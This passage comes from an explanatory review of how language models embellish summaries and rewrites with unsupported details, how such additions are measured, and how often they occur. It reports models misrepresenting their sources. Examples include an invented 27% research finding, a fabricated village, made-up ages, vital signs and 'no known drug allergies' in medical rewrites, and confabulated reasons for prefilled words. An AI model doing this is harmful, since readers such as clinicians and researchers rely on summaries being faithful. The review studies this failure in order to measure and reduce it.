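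A few lines of code could answer every question in the delayed test by finding the earlier prompt that contained the test word and checking whether the second word was blank. Most of the models had a d′ near zero, so they failed to use information in the conversation, provided that it was still there. The researchers left the context length (the amount of text a model can take in) at the default of the software that ran the models. If that limit was too short for some conversations, the software would have dropped the earliest pairs and no model could have found them. Llama 3.3 did well in the same experiment, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the defaults may have differed between models.

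The experiment has other limits. It measures only behaviour, the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it tests single words, which are very different from a summary of a news story. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters a model uses at once matters more than its total size, because Llama 4 did no better than much smaller models on several measures. This is a guess, because only one of the six models uses just some of its parameters at a time.

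### Wrong sources in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes statements about where facts came from. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested these statements with 200 factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. Each prompt included a wrong answer, such as a claim, attributed to a source, that David Nutter directed a film that was actually directed by Gus Trikonis. Eight models reasoned step by step before answering.

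A program searched the 2,263 responses that adopted the planted answer for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training". It flagged 15.2% of those from Llama 4 Maverick and between 3.6% and 6.2% of those from the other seven models. These rates are upper bounds, because a manual check found that about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms, which lowers Llama 4 Maverick's rate to about 9%. The rate may be higher when a model is free to choose its source, since well over half of the 2,263 responses came from prompts that told the model to answer only from the document.

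Some of the genuine cases also contain embellishments. In one, the answer planted in the prompt falsely placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick supported this claim by writing that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska. The prompt had not mentioned a village or a state, and no such village exists.

Jeripity Venkata also compared the reasoning from 71 cases in which a model accepted a planted answer under one instruction and rejected it under another. Once phrases that named a source were removed, the two texts scored 0.78 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.82 for texts that reached the same answer and 0.14 for texts about unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts in both texts about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer who also taught guitar, but accepted that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the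 other. Reading this kind of reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out which source determined the answer.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found a different mistake while testing how models treat premises that appear only in a question. In the main experiment, which used school arithmetic problems, a model was asked, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" It replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. The original problem supported neither premise, but the price let the model calculate an answer.

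Madiraju tested four models with 2 billion to 26 billion parameters, using 150 problems in each condition. The models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to label a question unanswerable when the premise was usable. This isn't necessarily an error, because nobody had told them to reject the question's premise, and it is reasonable to take "given that" to mean "assume that".

In a similar test with encyclopedia passages, one response began "The passage states:" and then quoted a premise about how many charters the Normans recorded each year, which appeared only in the question. Such responses are harder to excuse because a model can assume something for the sake of argument without saying that the passage contains it. Madiraju reports that such responses occurred "sometimes" and gives no rate.

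An embellished summary contains a different source error from these two. In Jeripity Venkata's cases, a model presents supplied information as its own knowledge, and in Madiraju's, it confuses two parts of the supplied material. In the B.B. King summary, the model presents knowledge from its training as if it came from the article. Ranjan and colleagues come closest to testing this last error, because they measured how often a model labels its own words as supplied.

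### Did the model mean to say that?

At every turn, software passes the conversation back to the model as text, so a user with the right access can write part of the model's reply. Researchers call this inserted text a *prefill*. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to test whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own words from words someone else had inserted.

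Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced the reply with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. Lindsey tested whether it also drew on a record of what it had been about to say. He repeated the test, but added a pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while the model read the original sentence. The model then disowned the word less often. He used the pattern for an unrelated word as a control, and adding the "bread" pattern after the prefill had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

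Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly in these tests, which used 50 pairs of sentences and words. When they accepted a planted word, they sometimes made up a reason for thinking of it. In another experiment, Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It sometimes added that the concept felt unusually intense, but Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be embellishments. He calls the whole ability highly unreliable. The models in the study are now well behind the best ones, so its rates are weak evidence about current systems.

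Even a reliable version of this ability might not catch an embellishment. The random word "bread" stands out because the model was unlikely to write it, but "15-time Grammy winner" is a likely phrase in a summary about King. If a model checks only whether it was likely to write a phrase, the 15 wins will pass.

### Keeping track of who wrote what

Models keep some internal record of who is speaking. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied conversations in which the user and the model took turns describing characters. They found that the model stored information about the current character differently from information about the previous one, whom the other speaker had described. Some of its record of older characters also depended on whether the same speaker had introduced them. But they found no label meaning "the user said this" that stayed with a fact throughout the conversation.

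They also found that a model can hold information without being able to use it for every purpose. A researcher's tool could read the previous character's traits from the model's internal state, but the model didn't use that copy to answer direct questions, such as whether anyone in the story was tall. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report that models also represent their default assistant character differently from characters in a story they are telling. But identifying the speaker isn't enough to find an embellishment, because every word of a summary has the same author, including the words that the article supports.

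A language model can recognize its own writing without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own replies. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with size. Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

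When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone had prefilled its answer, it relied on different internal information. They could change its verdict by altering its stored representation of the user's request after it had finished answering. For example, after the model had freely chosen a food to discuss, they replaced the stored request with one about haggis, and the model became more likely to report a prefill. This worked even when they made the change just as the model began to examine its answer, so it seems to have compared the request with the answer only when it had to give a verdict.

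### How far the human analogy goes

The most obvious difference from human memory is that a model summarising an article can draw on the article at every token, whereas a person who heard that a man dropped a pitcher can't hear the sentence again. An embellishment in the model's summary therefore looks more like a failure to check than a failure to remember.

Models don't seem to go back to the document when someone asks where an answer came from. As they read, they store an internal representation of every token and draw on these representations when processing later tokens. The same word can have different representations depending on what came before it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used this to separate the words of a conversation from the representations a model forms while processing them.

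Researchers gave four open models one-sentence documents such as "The capital of France is Tokyo" and asked for the capital. The models had instructions to follow a relevant document even when it was wrong, so they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the stored document with one about something else and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. In every case they analysed, the models still answered that it had come from the document, although they could quote the replacement correctly.

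In a second experiment, the researchers took two conversations with the same question and answer, "Paris". The document in one conversation stated that Paris was the capital, and the document in the other was a sentence about snow. The researchers copied the stored representation of the question and answer from one conversation into the other. The model's report of where the answer came from switched every time, although the document and the visible words of the question and answer stayed the same.

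This resembles human source monitoring more than one might expect, because the model infers a source from traces instead of consulting the original. It is less clear what the traces record. If the document contains "Paris" and the model already knew the answer, the trace might record that the model used the document, or only that the document contained the answer. The second kind of record would be enough to catch embellishments.

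Afendulev and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the model gave the expected answer and source, which was at least 92% of them in most conditions. Models therefore usually report a source sensibly when the document is one sentence long and they have two labels to choose from. The study doesn't show how accurate they would be with a ten-page report.

Related words give people false memories, but in the experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, models without a delay miscopied slightly fewer words when the two words in a pair were closely related. This is probably because the model would tend to write a related word anyway, so copying and guessing produce the same result. The same will happen when an article agrees with what the model learned in training, so a correct summary can't show whether the model used the article or its training.

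The comparison is also loose about what counts as coming from within. A person produces an imagined word at a particular moment, whereas a model's trained-in knowledge came from outside, through its training text, and the conversation contains no record of the model learning it. King's 15 wins are more like the books that people remembered in an office that had none. Both came from general knowledge about the subject, without anyone setting out to imagine them.

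The last difference is that people make most source judgments automatically, while a model may not. The prefill experiment by G. and Lindsey suggests that a model makes at least one kind of explicit judgment only when it needs to report the result. A request for a summary doesn't require the model to report where each detail came from, so the model might write an unsupported number without checking it, then identify the number as unsupported when someone asks. This also complicates audits in which a model checks its own earlier claims about a user, because the model may use an ability in the audit that it didn't use when writing the claims.

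### Two hypotheses

Two main hypotheses could explain embellishments in terms of source monitoring. The first is that models cannot distinguish details in the supplied material from details in their weights, because their internal state during writing contains little that separates the two. The second is that models can distinguish them but apply a lax criterion, so they write a detail as though the supplied material supported it even when the internal evidence for that is weak. The second hypothesis also covers a model that has the information but never uses it to judge a detail's source, since accepting every detail is the laxest possible criterion.

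The delayed word test favours the first hypothesis for most of the models tested, because their d′ was near zero, but Llama 3.3 was an exception. The work by Afendulev and colleagues favours the second hypothesis, at least for simple facts, because the models' stored traces were good enough to support the expected source report in most conversations.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support for the second hypothesis. It describes a detector, inspired by reality monitoring, that compares a model's internal state with and without a supplied passage. The detector is meant to distinguish passages that were probably in the training data from passages that were not. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 84% of the time on average across nine models, compared with about 57% for the best measures based only on how predictable the passage was.

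This shows that familiar material can leave a trace that is hard to see from outside the model. As Yu and colleagues say, it doesn't show which source the model used for any particular sentence. The familiar passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February 2018, so the detector may partly have learned to separate older text from newer. The detector also did poorly on another set of passages.

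The hypotheses predict different effects from a grounding instruction, which tells the model to use only the supplied material and to say what is missing. If a model has a lax criterion, like Ben in the worked example, the instruction should remove many embellishments and few supported details. If the model discriminates poorly, like Cleo, it should remove many supported details as well. If the model could not discriminate at all, a stricter criterion would make it write less, but the share of its details that the article supports would stay the same.

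## How can embellishment be measured?

To find out which hypothesis correctly predicts the effect of a grounding instruction, researchers need to count embellishments with and without the instruction. The usual method is to split the output into separate claims, keep the specific ones, check each against the supplied material, and count those the material doesn't support.

### From an answer to a list of claims

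*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with an invented help page about a free trial. Under its rules, the trial lasts 14 days, only new users who verify their identity are eligible, and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. A model's answer about these rules splits into five claims.

| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | contradicted |
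| Verification is not required | contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | baseless |

Only the email support is an embellishment. A count of everything unsupported would give three errors here, two of which are contradictions.

Splitting an answer into claims is useful because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported details. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that biographies by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. In RT4CHART, the model that splits the answer isn't given the help page, so the page can't influence how it words the claims. The model also has to keep words such as "not" and "may", because removing them changes what a claim means.

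Under the annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a claim is specific if someone could check it against a reliable reference. A revenue figure for Tesla qualifies, but "Tesla is very successful" does not. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a method that extracts only checkable claims, and criticises FActScore and a later method, SAFE, for extracting everything. Counting vague claims distorts the measured rate of embellishment because it enlarges the denominator.

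Even with this filter, the list of claims varies from run to run. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also checked 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

A judge model may overlook evidence in a long document, so Yu, Zhang and colleagues first show it a few sentences at a time. This can fail when the evidence is scattered. In the help-page example, no two neighbouring sentences contain everything needed to support the claim about the extension, so the judge wrongly labels it baseless on the first pass. A second pass over the whole page corrects the mistake.

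### Three rates that can disagree

Suppose there are *N* outputs. Output *i* has *wᵢ* words and *nᵢ* specific details, of which *uᵢ* are unsupported additions. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a rate:

$$\text{share of details}=\frac{\sum u_i}{\sum n_i}\qquad \text{density}=100\times\frac{\sum u_i}{\sum w_i}\qquad \text{share of outputs}=\frac{\text{outputs with } u_i\ge 1}{N}$$

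The density is the number of unsupported details per 100 words. If each detail has the same probability *p* of being an invention, independently of the others, an output with *n* details contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each detail independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a response with 40 details has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of containing at least one unsupported detail. Forty is a realistic number. Min and colleagues counted an average of 41 facts in 151-word biographies by Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it answers.

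| Model (150-word outputs) | Details per output | Share of details | Density | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 0.13 | 18% |
| B | 40 | 2% | 0.53 | 55% |
| C | 40 | 0.5% | 0.13 | 18% |

Models A and B invent the same share of their details, but B's outputs are three times as likely to contain an invention. Models A and C have the same density of inventions and the same share of outputs containing one, although C invents a quarter as large a share of its details and gives the reader four times as much information. The share of outputs containing an invention matters most to someone who will send a text without checking it. The share of details that are invented is better for comparing models that write at different levels of detail.

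Real inventions cluster in certain responses rather than occurring independently, partly because some models and tasks produce far more of them than others. In *RAGTruth*, annotators marked 14,289 passages in 17,790 responses, or 0.80 per response. If those passages had fallen at random, about 55% of responses would have contained at least one, but only 43% did.

Real models can also rank differently depending on which rate is used. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described local businesses from structured records for *RAGTruth*, GPT-4 had fewer marked passages in total (354 against 384), but more of its responses contained at least one (290 against 272). It also had more marked passages relative to length (a density of 0.27 against 0.18), which implies that its descriptions were shorter.

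More than half of GPT-4's marked passages (209) came from treating an empty field as "no", which the annotation rules counted as baseless. Without such passages, GPT-4 would have 145 and GPT-3.5 would have 315. The two models therefore look similar under this rule, but GPT-4 would look clearly better without it.

### Checking against the world

FActScore measures the share of facts in a response that a chosen knowledge source supports:

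$$f(y)=\frac{\text{facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all facts in } y}$$

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity AI. SAFE and VeriScore extended this approach to other subjects by checking claims against web search results.

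These scores can't detect an embellishment that happens to be true. A checker with web access will presumably confirm that B.B. King won 15 Grammys and count the claim in the summary's favour. The checker can also penalise faithful writing, such as an accurate summary of a private letter whose dates appear on no web page. The choice of evidence matters even for famous people. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the supported share fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

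Checking claims against the world can also reward padding. In VeriScore, a true claim counts toward the score even if it has nothing to do with the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the share of claims that were supported fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for other factual requests. These drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims, since the filter also removed some relevant ones.

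The formula can still be used, because Min and colleagues defined it for any knowledge source. If the source is the supplied material, one minus the score is the average share of unsupported claims per response. Ravichander and colleagues measure summaries and simplified texts this way. GPT-3.5 splits each text into facts and labels each fact as supported or unsupported by the original. The researchers checked 100 facts by hand for each task and agreed with 91% of the labels for summaries and 92% for simplified texts.

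Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, popularised a similar score for systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model. Their score, *faithfulness*, is the number of supported statements divided by the total number of statements. To test it, they had ChatGPT answer questions about 50 Wikipedia pages twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. In 95% of cases, the higher score went to the answer that human annotators judged more faithful. This was an easy test, because one of the two answers had no source to follow. It doesn't show whether Ragas can detect one invented detail in an otherwise faithful answer.

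Another tool, DeepEval, also has a faithfulness score, but it counts only contradictions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness of about 0.90 for answers based on retrieved passages and 0.978 for answers written with no passages at all. Without passages, there is nothing for an answer to contradict, so almost everything passes. This score can't detect embellishments because they add to the source without contradicting it.

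### What RAGTruth's labels add

The "baseless" label in *RAGTruth* covers additions that do not contradict the source. In one example, a customer review praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model wrote that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. In another, the source record listed takeout, and the model added delivery.

The annotators also marked baseless details that might well be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the source left unnamed. These make up 13.5% of all marked passages, and 29% of those in answers to questions, 10% in business descriptions and 8% in summaries. The annotators didn't research each claim, so these figures only roughly indicate how many of the additions are true.

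Incomplete labels are a bigger problem. Two people labelled each response, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses but on only 78.8% of individual passages. When other researchers rechecked 408 of the responses, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then used a language model to check the whole test set of 2,675 responses, and reread the 58% where the model disagreed with the original label. They found 1.68 times as many faulty responses as the original labels recorded. A spot check of 70 of the remaining responses found the labels almost always right.

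Some of the tenfold increase probably reflects a stricter standard rather than missed errors. Either way, rates based on the original labels are likely to be too low, and a detector that correctly flags an unlabeled passage is marked wrong.

### Questions that the material only partly covers

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured additions using three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material covers only the first and third parts. It states that the applicant pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but not what that entitlement is. A reader is tempted to conclude that healthcare is free for the whole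 family.

The test had five scenarios with six versions of the material each, for a total of 30 cases. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 also acted as the judge and gave every part of every answer one of six verdicts.

| Does the material cover the part? | What the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | answers from the material only | correct answer |
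| Yes | answers, but adds an unsupported claim | answer plus claim |
| Yes | does not answer | unnecessary withholding |
| No | makes no claim | correct withholding |
| No | makes a claim | unsupported claim |
| Either | declines on safety or policy grounds | refusal |

An added claim counts as embellishment even if it is true or hedged. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still contains a claim. Refusals have their own verdict because otherwise a model that refused everything would look careful.

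In the default condition, the prompt included the reference material but no instructions for using it. In the other condition, Mohammadi added a short grounding instruction.

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Added claim on a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

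The instruction almost eliminated gap-filling, and only Llama also withheld some answers it could have given as a result. Without the instruction, gap-filling rates depend heavily on the questions. Haiku's ranged from 40% in a scenario about family rights to 97% in one about automating job applications.

This looks much more like Ben's lax criterion than Cleo's poor discrimination. To compare them more exactly, we can count an answer to a covered part as a hit and a claim about an uncovered part as a false alarm. Llama's criterion then moves from −1.80, which is extremely lax, to about 0. But its d′ also rises, from about 1.0 to 3.0, which a change of criterion alone would not cause.

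The size of that rise is uncertain because small changes in a hit rate near 100% change d′ a lot. Still, the instruction seems to have made the model use information about what the material covered that it had mostly left unused before. That fits the version of the second hypothesis in which a model has the information but doesn't use it to identify a detail's source. The result applies best to gaps where a whole topic is missing, and an extra number in a summary may be harder for a model to detect.

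### The answers that remained

With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". These errors resemble the King summary that drops "may" from "may have had a minor heart attack", so they are closer to subtle conflict than to embellishment. Mohammadi's added-claim rate includes both kinds of error.

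Strengthened answers are also hard to judge. Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten responses, with 30 parts in each, without seeing the judge's verdicts. To compare the two sets of labels, he used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

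In the first round, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (κ = 0.89). Both disagreements were about correct answers with an extra claim, a case that had no verdict yet. He added a verdict for it, and in the second round agreement fell to 18 of 30 (κ = 0.45). After he wrote more detailed rules, agreement was 20 of 30 (κ = 0.52).

Mohammadi attributed five of his 12 disagreements with the judge in the second round to his own mistakes and three to the judge's, and considered four borderline. Both could easily tell whether a model had answered, but had more difficulty telling whether it had slightly overstated its answer.

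Mohammadi also tried Ragas on 20 of the responses he had labelled, five of which contained no unsupported claim. It gave all 20 less than a perfect score, and no cutoff separated those five from the other 15. Ragas counted advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. If Ragas counts such an admission as unsupported, a response that answers two parts of a question correctly and says the material doesn't cover the third scores two out of three, the same as one that invents the third answer.

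### How much depends on the judge

When Mohammadi replaced the Haiku judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the new judge found many more added claims in the same responses. For covered parts in the default condition, the rate rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku's responses and from 26% to 41% for Llama's. The larger rise for Haiku might mean that the Haiku judge was lenient towards its own writing, but the two models also write differently, and this experiment can't separate the explanations.

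Changing the judge also removed the difference between the models. Under the Haiku judge, Haiku handled 54% of all parts correctly and Llama 44%, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from 1 to 19. Under the Sonnet judge, Haiku handled 30% correctly and Llama 32%, and the interval for the gap ran from −11 to 8. The effect of the grounding instruction held up much better under the Sonnet judge, with gap-filling still falling from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

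This is a 30-case pilot by one author, who wrote the material and the rules and did all the hand-labelling. Anthropic makes both judges and one of the models under test. The instruction effect is large enough to hold despite these weaknesses, but the difference between the models isn't.

Judge models cause similar problems elsewhere. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models. For every judge, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement. Some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. A judge could also be consistent over repeated runs and still be strongly biased by the order of the options.

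The error rate RT4CHART would report depends on which model it uses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as broadly stable when they replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, which is fair for its overall accuracy. But on the 408 relabelled responses, their figures imply that GPT-4o mini flagged about 15% fewer responses than the human annotators had marked, while GLM-4.7 flagged about 22% more. On the larger set, GPT-4o mini flagged about 18% more and GLM-4.7 about 50% more.

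False alarms matter most when embellishments are rare. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 details, of which 20 are unsupported. If it catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it will flag 69 details and report a rate of 6.9% instead of 2%. Fewer than a third of its flags will be correct. The human check by Amatya and colleagues suggests this is a realistic worry. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

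### Inputs that make any answer an invention

Researchers can also ask for information they know is missing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls such questions *canaries*. The researcher verifies that the documents don't contain the answer, so any answer the system gives is unsupported, even if it is true. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a similar category of questions, which test whether a model makes up a value missing from a supplied document.

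When a test asks for details that the material is known to lack, nobody has to judge whether the material supports the answer, only whether the model gave one. A program can check this if the answer goes into a fixed field, as in the required-field test in *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), but prose usually needs a person or a judge model. The number of opportunities to invent is also known in advance, so a model can't lower its measured rate of invention by writing more supported details.

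The method also needs some answerable questions, because otherwise a model that never answers would get a perfect score. It measures only gap-filling, so no canary would have detected the added detail about how many Grammys King had won, which nobody had asked about.

### Comparing texts by their embeddings

Judge models are slow and expensive to run on every output, so some developers use *embeddings* instead. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions, so the angle θ between two arrows measures how different the texts are.

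Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses these angles to test whether a response *r* is closer to the question *q* or to the supplied text *c*:

$$\text{SGI}=\frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

A value above 1 means that the response is closer to the supplied text, which suggests that the model drew on it. On 10,000 questions from the HaluEval benchmark, faithful answers averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91. But researchers had asked ChatGPT to write those hallucinations, and deliberately false answers may be easier to detect than natural mistakes.

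Marín therefore had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory and invent what they didn't know. The test compared each invented answer with the correct one, and succeeded if the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's. Random guessing would succeed half the time. Depending on the embedding model, the success rate was 88% to 97% on HaluEval but only 69% to 78% on the human inventions. Detection in practice is harder, because there is only one answer and no second one to compare it with.

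Success depended on the words used in the invention. One answer described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, which brought in words from a different part of biology and moved the embedding. Another described a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The tax doesn't exist, but every word belongs in an answer about these accounts. The success rate was 57% in subjects where answers follow a fixed template and 88% in subjects where they explain how something works. One person wrote all the inventions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other writers or to models.

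*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) found the same weakness in 300 responses from *RAGTruth*, which models wrote without being asked to make errors. A detector that combined embeddings with related methods caught about 95% of the hallucinated responses, but it also flagged 88% of the faithful ones. On HaluEval, it did no better than chance, although Marín found that simple embedding similarity separated the answers very well there. The results may differ because Marín compared responses with the question, while Sinha compared them with the source document.

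A judge model did better in Sinha's HaluEval test, flagging only 7% of faithful answers, but it caught 67% of the hallucinated ones. When Sinha relaxed the embedding detector to catch about 67% as well, the detector still flagged roughly 78% of the faithful answers.

Embellishments are particularly hard to detect with this method. A phrase like "Daily from 4 pm to 7 pm" is typical of restaurant descriptions, and a few words barely change the embedding of a 150-word text. Comparing smaller pieces should help. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, which matches individual tokens by their internal representations, found 88% of the evident baseless text in answers to questions, but only 50% in summaries.

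## In which tasks do models add details, and how often?

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise one of his own studies. He and Kirsten Jack had run workshops in which two community groups, one of people with mental health needs and one of refugees and people seeking asylum, wrote poems about environmental change. The researchers then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study did not look at memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in it. Claude also gave the year of publication as 2019 instead of 2018.

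Illingworth caught the error only because he knew the paper. He doesn't say whether he attached the paper to his request. If he did, the memory gain is an embellishment in the strict sense. If he gave only the title, Claude had to answer from its weights, and the error is closer to naming the wrong mother for Afonso II. Either way, the invented detail looks like part of a research summary, since abstracts often report findings with percentages.

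Several studies have measured how often models add details in particular tasks. Some count whole rewrites that contain an invention, while others count separate claims, sentences or turns of a conversation, so their rates can't be ranked or averaged.

### Rewriting a patient's account

Rewriting is the clearest test of whether models add details. The user asks only for different wording, so the supplied material already contains everything the new text should say.

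In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) started with 1,000 practice cases for the US medical licensing exam. A Gemini model retold each case three times, as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who talks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then rewrote each account as a clinical case description and answered the exam question from their own rewrite. The prompt told them to keep every number, to leave approximate ages approximate, and not to "add, infer or interpret anything" beyond the account.

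One of the 12 models could not reliably produce usable rewrites, so the main counts cover 33,000 rewrites by the other 11. Two-thirds of these rewrites started from an account in a patient's voice, and 34% of those added an age, written in figures, that the account did not give. Half of the invented ages were at least eight years off.

The 34% understates the models' tendency to supply an age, because about half of the patients' accounts already gave one in figures. If nearly all the invented ages come from the other half, the models supplied an age for about 70% of those accounts. Some of those accounts gave the age in words or indirectly, but turning "fifty-three" into 53 would not produce an error of eight years.

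The models also invented measurements.

| Voice of the account | Rewrites with an invented vital sign, lab value or dose | Added items per rewrite | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 8% | 0.7 | 96% |
| Patient, money and work | 29% | 3.1 | 84% |
| Patient, family and tradition | 19% | 2.5 | 81% |

A program checked the ages and measurements by fixed rules, so those rates don't depend on a judge model. The rates in the last two columns come from a judge model, which counted only medically relevant additions in rewrites of 100 cases. No clinician checked its judgments.

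The illnesses and the instruction were the same in every row, but the models added much less when the account was already a clinical description. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The models had to write a case in the style of the licensing exam, and every case in the collection opens with the patient's age, because the researchers selected cases by searching for that opening. When a patient didn't give an age, a model had to invent one to follow this form, and it often did. But the patients' accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and Gemini wrote them with a more random sampling setting, so the form may not be the only cause.

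When models rewrote patients' accounts, around 30% of the items they added were stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies". A phrase like this is easy to overlook, but the next doctor will take it to mean that somebody asked about allergies and the patient reported none.

Of the invented measurements, 12% matched the original exam case. Singh and colleagues conclude that models occasionally recall the textbook case, which is plausible because the cases have been public for years. Some matches may be luck, since exam cases reuse the same normal values, such as a temperature of 37.0°C. With so few matches, most of these additions are unlike B.B. King's 15 Grammys, a true detail that the model added.

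When models rewrote patients' accounts, the share of rewrites containing invented details ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. Both models are small, so small models don't always invent details at a high rate.

In the judge's sample, each added detail lowered the chance of a correct answer to the exam question by about one percentage point. But rewriting helped overall. On patients' accounts, the 11 models answered 58.6% of questions correctly from their own rewrites, compared with 54.7% from the original accounts. Someone who checked only the answers would see an improvement and miss the invented blood pressures.

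The Gemini model that wrote the patients' accounts had also added details. One case describes a shopkeeper with diabetes whose behaviour has changed. In the version about family and tradition, he and his son have fasted and prayed for clarity, which the original case does not mention. A doctor would want to know whether a man with diabetes had been fasting. Three judge models looked for such medically relevant additions and found at least one in 79% to 94% of the patients' accounts, depending on the judge and the voice. The prompt asked for those voices, so it invited some of the additions. Additions to the plain clinical retellings are harder to excuse. The judges found them in 23%, 38% and 61% of cases, a spread that also shows how much the count depends on the judge.

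Models also add details when they rewrite scientific texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists differences between the originals and the rewrites. One rewrite adds a closing clause about "shedding new light" on human migration, which is padding. Another describes a titration, a standard chemical measurement, that the original does not mention. This could mislead anyone who tried to repeat the experiment.

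### Describing a user

Many assistants now store notes about their users and use them when writing, though the notes often contain very little information. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MirageBench. It has 150 imaginary users, and the model gets exactly three facts about each, in the user's own words. For example, one user works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee.

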